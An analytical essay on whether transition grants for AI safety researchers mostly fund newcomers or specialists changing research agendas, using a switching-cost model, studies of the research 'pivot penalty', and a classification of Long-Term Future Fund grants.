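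For many staff, nine months of living costs may be the wrong amount to offer. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. Anyone with a reasonable share of that can pay for their own career break. Other staff would lose far more than a grant could replace. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. That was ten times BlueDot's largest transition grant. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

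Jacob Coxon also gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his stock would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he may have been able to afford the loss. He was not an alignment specialist. His resignation post, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, describes three years of research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

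Coxon's explanation of why others stayed had little to do with pay. In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen anyway and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be heading for catastrophe. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack, and a grant can't supply that access.

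Benton's situation is closer to Hanna's, because he worked on Anthropic's safety team. He left in late August 2026 for a job at the independent evaluator METR, and he doesn't mention a grant in his account. People with his experience can often get a salary from their next employer, so they need a transition grant only if that employer won't pay them while they learn. A grant would matter more to someone who joined a company recently, has little stock to sell and wants to try an agenda in which nobody will hire them yet. A funder could find out how many such people there are by offering them nine months' pay.

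## The case that the money mostly brings in newcomers

Nine months' pay is a much larger sum for some people than for others, so a funder that offers everyone the same grant will mostly attract people who give up little to take it. A simple decision rule makes this more precise. A person moves if

G + V > C

where G is the grant, V is the gain the person expects from the new work, and C is the switching cost, all in dollars. V includes any later rise in pay, but also what it is worth to the person to do work they find more useful or interesting than their present work. C includes the pay they lose during the transition, plus the sum that would just make up for lost output, lost standing and the risk of finding no job. The grant therefore has to be larger than C − V. If V is already larger than C, the person will move without a grant, though they may well accept one.

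Suppose a funder offers $60,000 each to a recent graduate, a specialist who lives on research stipends, and a specialist at an AI company. Each would need nine months to make the transition, and each values the new work at $30,000. These figures are illustrative.

| | Recent graduate | Specialist on stipends | Specialist at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over nine months | $45,000 | $72,000 | $300,000 |
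| Other switching costs | $5,000 | $38,000 | $40,000 |
| Total switching cost (C) | $50,000 | $110,000 | $340,000 |
| Expected gain (V) | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Grant must exceed (C − V) | $20,000 | $80,000 | $310,000 |
| Offered $60,000 | Accepts | Declines | Declines |
| Offered $200,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

The pay figures are at least realistic. MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, offers $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, according to MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). Bergal and colleagues record that the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to alignment, $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, which puts the full stipend at about $8,300 a month. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised a post at $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

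Only the graduate accepts $60,000. If the funder raises its offer to $200,000, the most that BlueDot pays, the specialist on stipends accepts too. That offer is still $110,000 too low for the company specialist, who would accept it only if the new work were worth more than $140,000 to them. The funder could remove its cap, but the $310,000 needed to move that one person could move 15 graduates. Hanna has an employer but probably doesn't earn an AI company's salary, so she would fall somewhere between the two specialists.

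### When each person gets a different offer

Real funders don't offer everyone the same sum. BlueDot Impact agrees on an amount with each person based on their "plan and needs", and the Long-Term Future Fund based its offers on what people could earn in industry. The fund's 70% rule was generous to specialists on low stipends. If the specialist in the example could earn as much in industry as Hanna, they would get $105,000 under the rule, well over the $80,000 they need.

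The company specialist would get $210,000 under the same rule, which is still $100,000 too little. The specialist would give up the other 30% of their salary, or $90,000, on top of any loss of standing. In practice the fund favored people on low pay even more than this rule would. One of its guest managers said that it probably wouldn't pay 70% to someone who could make $300,000, but that 100% or more seemed reasonable for someone who could make $50,000.

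Some newcomers, however, earn more than some specialists. A software engineer earning $200,000 a year has no alignment career to lose, but would give up $150,000 in salary over nine months. If the engineer's other figures match the graduate's, the grant has to exceed $125,000, so the engineer costs more to move than the specialist on stipends. A funder that selected only for low cost would pay for some specialists and turn away many newcomers.

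Specialists may also need less time to switch. They already know how researchers train and test language models, which results matter and whom to ask for help. If the specialist on stipends could switch in three months, they would lose $24,000 in pay and would move for anything over $32,000. The company specialist would move for a little over $110,000, and that price would reach $200,000 only if learning took more than five months. The saving depends on how different the two agendas are. Hanna expects to need the full nine months, although by the end she would be a net benefit to a control team, which few newcomers could manage so soon.

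The rule covers only what a person will accept, and a funder also has to consider what the move would add. In the example, moving the specialist on stipends costs four times as much as moving the graduate. Suppose the graduate's work would be worth 1 unit a year and the specialist's work in the new agenda would be worth 6. The old agenda loses the specialist, so the move adds 6 minus the value of their old work. That is more than four graduates would add only if the old work was worth less than 2, so the specialist would have to become more than three times as useful by switching. That could be true of someone whose agenda has failed, but it is a lot to expect of someone moving between two reasonable agendas. This is probably the best reason to think that careful funders will mostly choose newcomers.

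### Who applies and what a funder can see

The published grant terms do little to encourage specialists to apply. BlueDot tells applicants that they don't need a conventional AI safety background, which reassures people from outside the field. None of Coefficient Giving's nine example applicants is changing research agendas.

The examples are old, though. An earlier version of Coefficient Giving's page, from when the programme had only just opened to people later in their careers, lists the same nine examples, plus a tenth about someone who wanted to go to journalism school. The funder has barely changed the list since, so it is a poor guide to which applicants the funder wants today.

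The number of newcomers probably matters more than the wording. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Pivotal, another research fellowship, says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. Its seven cohorts have produced 129 alumni, which implies more than 4,000 applications at a 3% acceptance rate.

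With applicant numbers like these, most grants can go to newcomers even if the funder prefers specialists. Suppose 1,000 newcomers apply and 3% succeed, while 40 specialists apply and 25% succeed. The funder makes 30 grants to newcomers and ten to specialists, although each specialist was about eight times as likely to get one. The weakness of this argument is that the numbers count applications for fellowships rather than transition grants, and one keen graduate may apply for half a dozen fellowships. The number of specialists who apply for transition grants is not public.

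A list of fictional grants provides a little evidence on how one funder ranked the two groups. The Long-Term Future Fund published the list in 2023 to show donors what it would pay for at different budgets. Parikh sorted six months of real applications by score and grouped them into budget bands. He and another manager, Linch Zhang, picked some at random from each band, and Zhang altered and blended these into representative examples.

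One of the fictional applicants, a computer science PhD graduate, wants $85,000 for a year to switch to agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. The fund has already paid this applicant to learn machine learning safety, "without substantial results". The application falls below the fund's bar at the time, though it would have passed before November 2022. Another applicant, a physics PhD student who wants $7,500 for a four-month move into AI safety, is above the bar.

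Either the poor results or the higher price could explain this apparent preference for newcomers. Another applicant above the bar is a former research manager at an effective altruism organisation, who wants $32,000 to recover from a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research, possibly on digital sentience. Plenty of newcomers also miss the bar, including one who wants $75,000 for a master's degree in conflict and security. The list is more useful as evidence of who was applying. Zhang described a common kind of borderline application as coming from a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted money for independent research that the fund's managers didn't find compelling.

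Funders can also see when someone enters the field more easily than when a researcher changes agenda. If a software engineer leaves Microsoft for a government safety institute, the move shows on their CV. An alignment researcher who changes agenda may keep the same job title, and a funder would have to read their papers to notice.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant records make a move into safety research easier to spot than a change of direction within it. In February 2023 the fund gave Gerold Csendes $8,200 for a project "transitioning from AI capabilities to AI Safety research", a description that is enough to identify the move. The entry for Alex Turner's $220,000 grant gives no sign that Turner's research questions had changed, and a reader has to find the previous grants to notice.

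The fund manager who recommended Turner's grant knew about the change because he had followed the research for years. A funder that reads work samples and weekly updates should also know when a recipient changes direction. But new entrants to the field are easier to count and to explain to a donor. To report that researchers moved to a better agenda, a funder has to defend its judgement about which agenda is better, and the researchers who stayed with the old one will probably disagree. It would be natural for a funder to put more money into results it can demonstrate, although none has said that it does.

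### Whether newcomers are the right people to fund

Even if most of the money goes to newcomers, that may be the right use for it. A funder that wants more work on control can pay for new people to learn it from the start, without having to persuade anyone to leave interpretability. MATS's *Stream overview* describes a programme in which each stream has its own research agenda, methods and mentors, so a funder could support the streams it thinks the field needs.

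Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment, 100 of them on control, and a funder wants to raise control's share to a quarter. It could move 150 specialists from other agendas or train 200 newcomers in control. At the prices in the earlier example, moving the specialists would cost $12 million and training the newcomers would cost $4 million. Training newcomers would also take nobody from the other agendas, which is an advantage if the funder turns out to be wrong about control.

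But someone has to train the 200 newcomers. If 30 of the 100 control researchers can supervise, and each can take two people a year, training all 200 will take more than three years. The specialists would also need time from these supervisors, but probably less.

In her 2026 review of talent constraints in AI safety, Weronika Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from the field's research fellowships that year, but concluded that the field was short of senior researchers who could mentor them. Research managers seemed particularly hard to find. She thought new training programmes would still be valuable if they drew on more senior people or filled specific gaps in hiring.

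Her review mostly synthesizes other people's published work. In late April 2026 she collected all the posts and documents she could find from roughly the previous three years, leaving out some that seemed unreliable or outdated. She also drew on five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and conversations with people in various other jobs. She had been in the field for only four months, and she warns that much of the review relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

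Her conclusion about mentors therefore isn't independent of what MATS found. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described organisations that had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise juniors, and so took on only candidates who could work with little help. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Still, its main work is training early-career researchers, so it had little reason to exaggerate how many of them there are.

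The interviews also suggest that a newcomer's training may not stay useful for long. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work. They had found that juniors often accept badly designed AI-generated code that experienced engineers notice. At the time, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, which suits a newcomer trained in one. Most of them expected people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years. Some specialists can create new paradigms, but five years of work on someone else's agenda is weak evidence of that ability.

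"Plentiful" also needs qualification. Żurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite rejecting nearly everyone who applies. Either most applicants aren't good enough, or the programmes can't tell which ones are. She suspects the programmes lose promising people for fairly random reasons, because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. A grant to a good newcomer whom the fellowships have missed could still be very valuable.

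A shortage of senior people doesn't automatically justify paying specialists to switch either. If Hanna moves to control, the field has as many senior researchers as before, and for some months she will take up a mentor's time herself. The benefit comes later, if she can supervise newcomers in an agenda that has too few supervisors. Some of her experience should carry over. The interviewees thought perhaps the most elusive skill was research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and keep projects to a sensible size, and Hanna has had five years to develop it. She might be useful even sooner as a research manager because, as Żurek points out, a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

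Senior people from outside the field would increase the total. A machine learning professor who has never worked on alignment is a newcomer, but has probably supervised doctoral students for years. Such people are expensive, however. When readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's report argued about academic pay, one looked up a Berkeley computer science professor and found earnings of more than $300,000 a year. Nine months at that rate comes to at least $225,000, which is more than BlueDot's largest grant. Unless the university pays for part of a sabbatical, a cap that excludes specialists at AI companies will therefore also exclude some of the newcomers best able to train the rest.

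## The case that lost expertise, not lost income, keeps specialists in place

Even if a funder paid Hanna everything she would earn elsewhere, she might stay in interpretability. After five years in the field, she can often tell early when an experiment is going wrong, and other interpretability researchers read her papers because they know her name. If she moved to AI control, she would have neither advantage for a while, however large her stipend.

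If specialists stay in their field because they would lose the use of their expertise, a grant that replaces their income doesn't address what keeps them there. There is good evidence that researchers have less influence when they move away from what they know. There is much less evidence that they stay for this reason, since people also stay because they enjoy their work or still believe in it.

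### How far a researcher has moved

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured changes of direction across millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cites with the journals the same researcher had cited over the previous three years:

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats each set of citations as a list of counts, one per journal. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

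Suppose Hanna's papers from the last three years cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her first control paper cites B three times and a new journal, C, four times. Only B appears in both lists, so the dot product is 40 × 3 = 120. The lists have vector lengths of 50 and 5, so the similarity is 120 / (50 × 5) = 0.48 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The pivot size would be 1 if she had cited only C, and 0 if she had cited only A and B in the same proportions as before.

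Three papers on COVID-19 illustrate these numbers. A researcher who already studied coronaviruses and bat viruses scored 0.18 for a paper on isolating the new virus. Another, who moved from HIV and influenza to a COVID-19 vaccine, scored 0.51. A third, who had been modelling crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the pandemic.

### The size of the penalty

The main sample was 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

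The penalty also affects more ordinary papers. On average, the lowest-pivot papers ranked at the 58th percentile for citations and the highest-pivot papers at the 36th. Hill and colleagues also followed about a million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

Some of this gap could arise because weaker researchers pivot more. To check, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person published between 2005 and 2010. Across all researchers in that sample, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points. The drop was 4.1 points within one researcher's work, and 3.1 points within one researcher's papers in the same journal. A journal's readers presumably know an author's name equally well whichever paper they read, so a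 lack of reputation probably doesn't explain the whole penalty.

The penalty is only about a sixth steeper ten years into a career than at the start. If it came mainly from abandoning accumulated knowledge, it should be much larger for older researchers. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the estimated penalty was largest in the first three years of a career, although the difference between career stages could be chance.

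*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even earlier, in applications to doctoral programmes. Applicants who wanted to change discipline did worse, although they had little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to reduce the penalty by about three quarters, though the evidence is only suggestive.

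Part of the problem may therefore be that people in the new field can't tell whether a newcomer is any good. A control researcher willing to vouch for Hanna might help her more than another three months' pay, which is one reason to pay for mentors as well as living costs. But the admissions committees may have been partly right, since the students who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work.

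Nature's editors responded to the pivot penalty by arguing that science should encourage people to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Such encouragement would help Hanna if her problem was how other people received her work, but it would help less if her first control papers weren't very good.

### When earlier work loses its credibility

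Hanna wants to leave because she has lost faith in her agenda. Researchers are in a similar position when a journal retracts a paper they have built on. Hill and colleagues studied what happens to them, using 13,455 retractions.

The treated group consisted of researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction but had not written it. The control group had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate beforehand. The study compared how the two groups' work changed after the retraction. It repeated the comparison in psychology, where a large project published in 2015 had tried to reproduce 100 studies from 2008 and failed to reproduce 64.

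| Treated researchers | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 percentage points |
| Repeatedly cited a psychology study that failed to replicate | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 percentage points |

All changes are relative to the control group. People who relied more heavily on a retracted paper changed direction more and lost more impact. Only 5% of papers are hits, so a fall of 0.7 points is a noticeable loss for such a small average change of direction. The psychology estimate is much less precise because the group is small.

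This is the closest parallel to an alignment agenda losing credibility, but it doesn't show whether Hanna should leave. It compares researchers whose work relied on retracted work with researchers whose work didn't, and she no longer believes she is in the second group. She would want to know whether researchers who changed direction after a retraction did better than those who carried on, but the study doesn't separate them. The retraction may also have harmed researchers in ways unrelated to changing direction. For example, some probably spent months checking their old results.

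The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject rather than forcing them out of an old one. Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals had published highly cited papers in the past. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more coauthors than was typical in their field, and the researchers who wrote them worked with new collaborators unusually often. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but the pivot penalty appeared with or without them.

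Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of fields among COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% among 2020 papers on other subjects. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference could be noise. Moving may also be easier when many colleagues are moving at the same time and nobody has had years to become an expert. If so, Hanna would do better to join a new agenda early than to wait until it has its own specialists.

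### What research funding changes

The pivot penalty appears in papers whether or not they acknowledge a grant. Papers with large pivots are less likely to acknowledge one, which Hill and colleagues consider natural because grants tend to support specific agendas.

The result shows that research funding in general doesn't remove the penalty, which a supporter of the lost-expertise view could take as evidence that money doesn't help. It leaves open whether paid retraining would remove the penalty. An ordinary research grant pays for results on an agreed subject, while a transition grant would pay Hanna to spend nine months learning, and the study doesn't identify anyone who had money for that. Some of the funded papers with large pivots may even have been side projects that researchers did while a grant paid for their usual work. *The Elasticity of Science* found that even small changes of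 topic take a lot of money to induce, but it too studied grants for research.

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers think they changed direction. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, draws on conversations with 21 biomedical scientists for the Research on Research Institute. Almost all of them mentioned serendipity, and several said that failures had led them to new work. Sometimes an employer made the decision, as when institutions moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19. Others changed direction because of their collaborators, and one described collaborations as "where a lot of the magic happens".

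Researchers also mentioned money, mostly as a source of freedom. Many who had changed direction could do so because their funding gave them some protected space. One compared some funders to trains, which can only follow the track, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn recommends flexible grants and more tolerance of failure. She also wants researchers to have longer-term stability, so that worries about security are less likely to outweigh their interest in a new direction.

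Neither the income view nor the expertise view fully explains these accounts. A grant that let Hanna spend a day a week on control without leaving her team would give her protected space and let her keep most of her expertise and standing while she found out whether she liked the work. BlueDot Impact's full-time rule rules this out. However, the interviews were about changes between winning a grant and publishing the results, and many such changes are probably smaller than Hanna's. Twenty-one people are also too few to show which of these influences matters most.

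### Machine learning after 2012

In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that was far better than its predecessors at recognising images. Over the following years, deep learning displaced many of the statistical methods on which people had built careers in machine learning, the parent discipline of much alignment research.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, in the decade before the deep learning upheaval. They scored how closely the text of each researcher's new papers resembled that of their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had always studied therefore counted as having moved.

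After 2012, researchers who stayed ten points closer to their old work published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for citations. Researchers who moved further therefore published less, as Hanna would expect, but their papers had more impact on average, which is the reverse of the pivot penalty. The popularity of deep learning topics explained only about a fifth of the difference.

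The researchers who moved least were those who had recently published the most or worked in large, long-standing teams. Bao and colleagues point out that this may be rational, because people with the most output have the most to lose. This is the best support for the claim that specialists stay because of what they would give up. A more mundane explanation is that productive people have more half-finished papers to publish, so their work would look much the same for a year or two even if they had already decided to leave.

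The impact results are also less certain than they look. When Bao and colleagues matched researchers who stayed close to their old work with similar researchers who moved, those who stayed still published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in impact shrank to about one percentile point, which could be chance. The researchers who moved furthest may also have had the skills that transferred best to deep learning, in which case others could not have expected the same benefit.

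Deep learning succeeded, but in 2012 most machine learning researchers thought that deep networks were impractical, and someone who had switched to a different new approach would have lost both their old expertise and the benefit of the new field. Nobody can yet tell Hanna whether control will be as successful in alignment as deep learning was in machine learning.

### Applying this to alignment

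The pivot measure could easily underestimate Hanna's move. Interpretability and control researchers both cite papers from the big machine learning conferences, so her first control paper might score no higher than the coronavirus researcher's 0.18, even though she would have needed nine months to learn to write it.

The measure could also overestimate how far a researcher has moved. Publication databases treat each year's conference as a separate journal, so a computer scientist can appear to change direction just by citing this year's papers. Hill and colleagues found ten small fields where larger pivots were not associated with lower impact, and the three largest of those were branches of computer science. Bigger branches of computer science showed the usual penalty. Bao and colleagues' text comparison would probably suit alignment better.

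Citations are a poor measure of how well alignment research serves its purpose. If an AI company adopted a control procedure that Hanna designed, the procedure might prevent a disaster and still attract few citations. A paper can also collect hundreds of citations because many other researchers work on the same agenda and need related work to cite.

Even if citations were a fair measure, the penalty would not settle whether Hanna should move. When scientists enter a new broad field, such as going from biology to engineering, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7, and their chance of writing a hit falls by roughly 40%. If Hanna's chance fell that much and she wrote as many papers as before, a hit in control would have to be worth about 1.7 times as much as one in interpretability to make up for the loss. Someone who expects interpretability to come too late to be useful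 could easily believe it is worth that much.

The study also measures the penalty for entering a new field but not how long it lasts, so it provides little evidence about a researcher's third year there. Because the measure looks back only three years, a researcher who moved to control in 2026 and stayed would be producing small pivots by 2030, and the study would count those papers as ordinary work in her own field.

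On short timelines, nine months is already a lot of time to lose to retraining, and a slow recovery afterwards would add to the loss. Among the machine learning researchers, the difference in impact between those who stayed and those who moved was close to zero until 2015, then grew until at least 2022. The delay was probably due in part to the field itself taking time to change. But if the benefits of a move within alignment took as long to appear, a researcher who thinks only the next two years matter would have little reason to move.

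### Whether AI makes retraining quicker

AI could shorten the nine months. It can explain unfamiliar papers to Hanna, write much of her code and help her reproduce control experiments that would once have taken weeks.

Scientists seem to be moving into new fields more often. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, studied 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedical fields. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the previous trend. Average pivot size rose from 0.223 to 0.256 among the most established authors and barely changed among junior ones. This is consistent with AI mostly helping people who already knew how to do research and lacked only the vocabulary and methods of a new field.

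But this doesn't prove that AI caused the change. Authors whose papers showed more signs of AI writing were already exploring more before 2023, although the gap has widened since. Authors can also publish in a new field without becoming good at it.

Experiments on learning are less encouraging. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). The AI group scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI, and didn't finish the learning task significantly faster. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

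Other trials found benefits. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

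People can also easily misjudge how much they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was unavailable, and their assisted results made them look more skilled than they were. If AI had written most of Hanna's code, both she and a funder reading her weekly updates could overestimate how much she had learned.

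None of these studies timed an experienced researcher learning a new specialty. Their tests may also be too strict, since a control team would let Hanna use AI every day. She would mostly need to know which experiments are worth running and when a result is too good to be true, and a quiz on a software library doesn't measure that.

If AI cut Hanna's retraining from nine months to five, a grant of $7,000 a month would cost $35,000 instead of $63,000, and she would lose less research. But if the same tools let a good physicist new to the field become useful in control within a year, Hanna's five years of experience would matter less to a funder choosing between the two.

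## Who has received the grants

If transition grants mainly bring in newcomers, public records should show many people entering alignment and very few specialists changing research agendas. The Long-Term Future Fund's records are the best place to check, because the fund named most of its recipients and often explained why it chose them. Its *May 2021* report covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes 32 of the 34 grants from the second half of that year and omits the other two at the recipients' request.

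This report groups the grants by kind of career move, which the fund didn't do, and another reader would probably place a few of them differently.

### Sorting the 2021 grants

A grant counts here if it mainly paid for one or two people's own research, study or living costs. Grants for organisations, larger teams, events, courses, media or hiring other people don't count. That leaves 13 grants from the May report and 23 from the December report, which fall into four groups:

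- Entry: someone prepares for or begins work in a field where they have done little or nothing before.
- Continued work: someone gets more time or money for research they were already doing.
- Change of agenda: someone with an established line of research moves to a different one in the same field.
- Unclear: the description doesn't give enough of the person's history to tell.

The fund also paid for work on biosecurity, forecasting and AI governance, so the table separates alignment research from everything else.

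| Kind of move | Alignment grants | Money for alignment grants | Grants in other subjects | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 7 | $399,784 | 5 | 12 |
| Continued work | 5 | $162,355 | 6 | 11 |
| Change of agenda | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 4 | $227,125 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 16 | $789,264 | 20 | 36 |

None of the 16 alignment grants clearly paid a specialist to change research agenda. Newcomers received more than twice as much money as continuing researchers, but $250,000 of it went to one person, Amon Elders, for a doctorate. Excluding that grant, continuing researchers received slightly more than newcomers.

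Redirection is rare in these records, as the newcomer view holds, but it would be wrong to conclude that newcomers received nearly all the grants. A scheme that paid only for career changes would presumably have funded fewer continuing researchers.

The sample is also small, since only twelve grants can be classified here. If one in ten of the fund's alignment grants went to specialists changing agenda, twelve grants chosen at random would still include none of them about 28% of the time. If the share were one in five, that would happen only about 7% of the time. So redirection is unlikely to have been common, but this count can't rule it out.

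### The doubtful cases

Any of the four unclear alignment grants could be the missing case of a researcher changing agendas. The one most likely to resemble Hanna's case gave $90,000 to an anonymous person with "a strong track record in AI alignment" to work independently for six months. That is $15,000 a month, about twice what Hanna would get per month from BlueDot's average grant spread over nine months. The published explanation is a single sentence and doesn't show whether the recipient was leaving an old agenda or had left an employer to continue the same research.

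Chad DeChant, a final-year doctoral student at Columbia, also received $90,000. He had recently switched advisers to work on getting AI agents to report their own actions accurately. His new adviser had no grant to support him, so the award replaced the funding he had lost. The grant description doesn't include his earlier research topic, and he may not have been an alignment specialist before the switch.

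The other two went to a pseudonymous applicant with an idea for an interpretability tool and to an anonymous researcher who was going to collaborate with a safety organisation where they had worked. If all four grants paid for changes of agenda, grants for such changes would make up a quarter of the alignment total.

Some of the other classifications could also be wrong. Adam Shimi counts as a newcomer in May, when the fund gave him $60,000 to move from theoretical computer science into AI research, although he had already been writing about alignment for some months. By December he counts as a continuing researcher. Peter Hartree, who had worked for several years at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, received $60,000 to study and consider a broader career shift. His grant is hard to classify because the description does not say what he would move into.

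David Manheim is harder to classify. In May the fund gave him $80,000 for a project on the structure of risks from AI. That grant doesn't count here because it paid for a team of seven. In December it gave him $70,000 to continue his work on biological risk and policy and set up an organisation in Israel. This counts as continued work because he had a history in that subject too. Someone who works on several subjects can move most of their time from one to another without appearing to change direction.

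### What the fund managers were comparing

Some of the money for continuing researchers bought more hours of the same work. One anonymous researcher received $30,000 to free up time, and Shimi received a $17,355 top-up as his second grant because he was short of money. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, renewed support for a doctoral student at Oxford who planned to spend it on things like office equipment and a cleaner. Gleave expected $20,000 a year to buy between two and eight extra productive hours a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour.

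He was willing to pay slightly more for an existing researcher's time than for a new one's. He preferred ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produce one, for the same total, because a larger field spends more time on communication. But he also thought that, other things being equal, money would make more difference to someone about to start a doctorate than to someone already in one, who would probably stay in the field anyway.

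The first argument favours existing researchers and the second favours newcomers. Neither considers paying an existing researcher to work on something different.

Gleave thought about changes of direction mainly as something that newcomers might fail to make later. The Oxford student had worked on causal inference, which Gleave considered useful training but not directly important for reducing long-term risk. He expected the student to move to more relevant work, but saw about a 25% chance that this wouldn't happen within three years. He wrote that research directions can be "surprisingly sticky", partly because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work.

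Hanna has this problem too. Control teams would see five years of interpretability papers on her CV, and a grant wouldn't change that. A funder that worries about newcomers getting stuck in the wrong subject has the same reason to worry about specialists.

### How Alexander Turner changed agenda

Alexander Turner's grants show the clearest change of research agenda in the fund's records. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) introduced him as a graduate student at Oregon State University who studied AI agents in terms of the range of goals they can achieve. Turner's early work used that idea to define an impact measure, a way of discouraging an AI system from causing large side effects. He then used the same idea to study power-seeking, asking why systems with very different goals might all try to keep their options open.

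| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $30,000 | A thesis on "limited agent foundations", covering systems that don't pursue goals to extremes and that accept correction |
| September 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| Spring 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising how to avoid side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | A supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
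| March 2023 | $115,411 | A team of five working on steering vectors |
| April 2023 | $220,000 | A year of work on shard theory and interpretability |

Steering vectors are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. Work on them involves experiments on trained networks, which is very different from proving theorems about ideal agents. In *My Research*, Turner (2024) looks back on low-impact AI, power-seeking and shard theory as three separate bodies of work. He had spent several years on the first two, so he was a specialist changing direction when he moved to shard theory.

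Oliver Habryka, who evaluated these grants, doubted the research from the beginning. In 2019 he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the central problems of alignment, and he would probably not have recommended the grant if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about it. But he liked that Turner had taught himself by reading mathematics textbooks and reviewing them in public, asked for criticism early, and quickly produced original ideas.

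By 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but more open to the approach. He also argued that work many people doubt is, in general, worth funding because fewer people will do it otherwise. By 2023, despite his doubts, he thought Turner's grants were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

None of these was a transition grant. Turner seems to have changed research subjects between the 2021 grant and the 2023 ones, and the fund lists only the $31,500 supplement for that period. Its description mentions a fellowship but no research subject, so the money could have supported old work, new work or both. Turner's main income presumably came from the fellowship itself.

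This is decent evidence that flexible support can allow a specialist to change agenda, but weaker evidence that it would be enough for Hanna. The fund's descriptions don't include how long Turner took to learn the new methods, and people expected him to be learning because he was a student and then a fellow. If Hanna's only income is a job that requires interpretability results, a $31,500 supplement would cover about four and a half months at BlueDot's average rate.

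### Trusting the person

Habryka and Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager, both gave weight to the person as well as the project. Hubinger wanted to give researchers who had already done good work "a sort of tenure", so that they would feel comfortable pursuing ideas that others found unexciting. When Manheim received an earlier grant in 2019, Habryka wasn't excited about the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement and told him to work on whatever he thought best.

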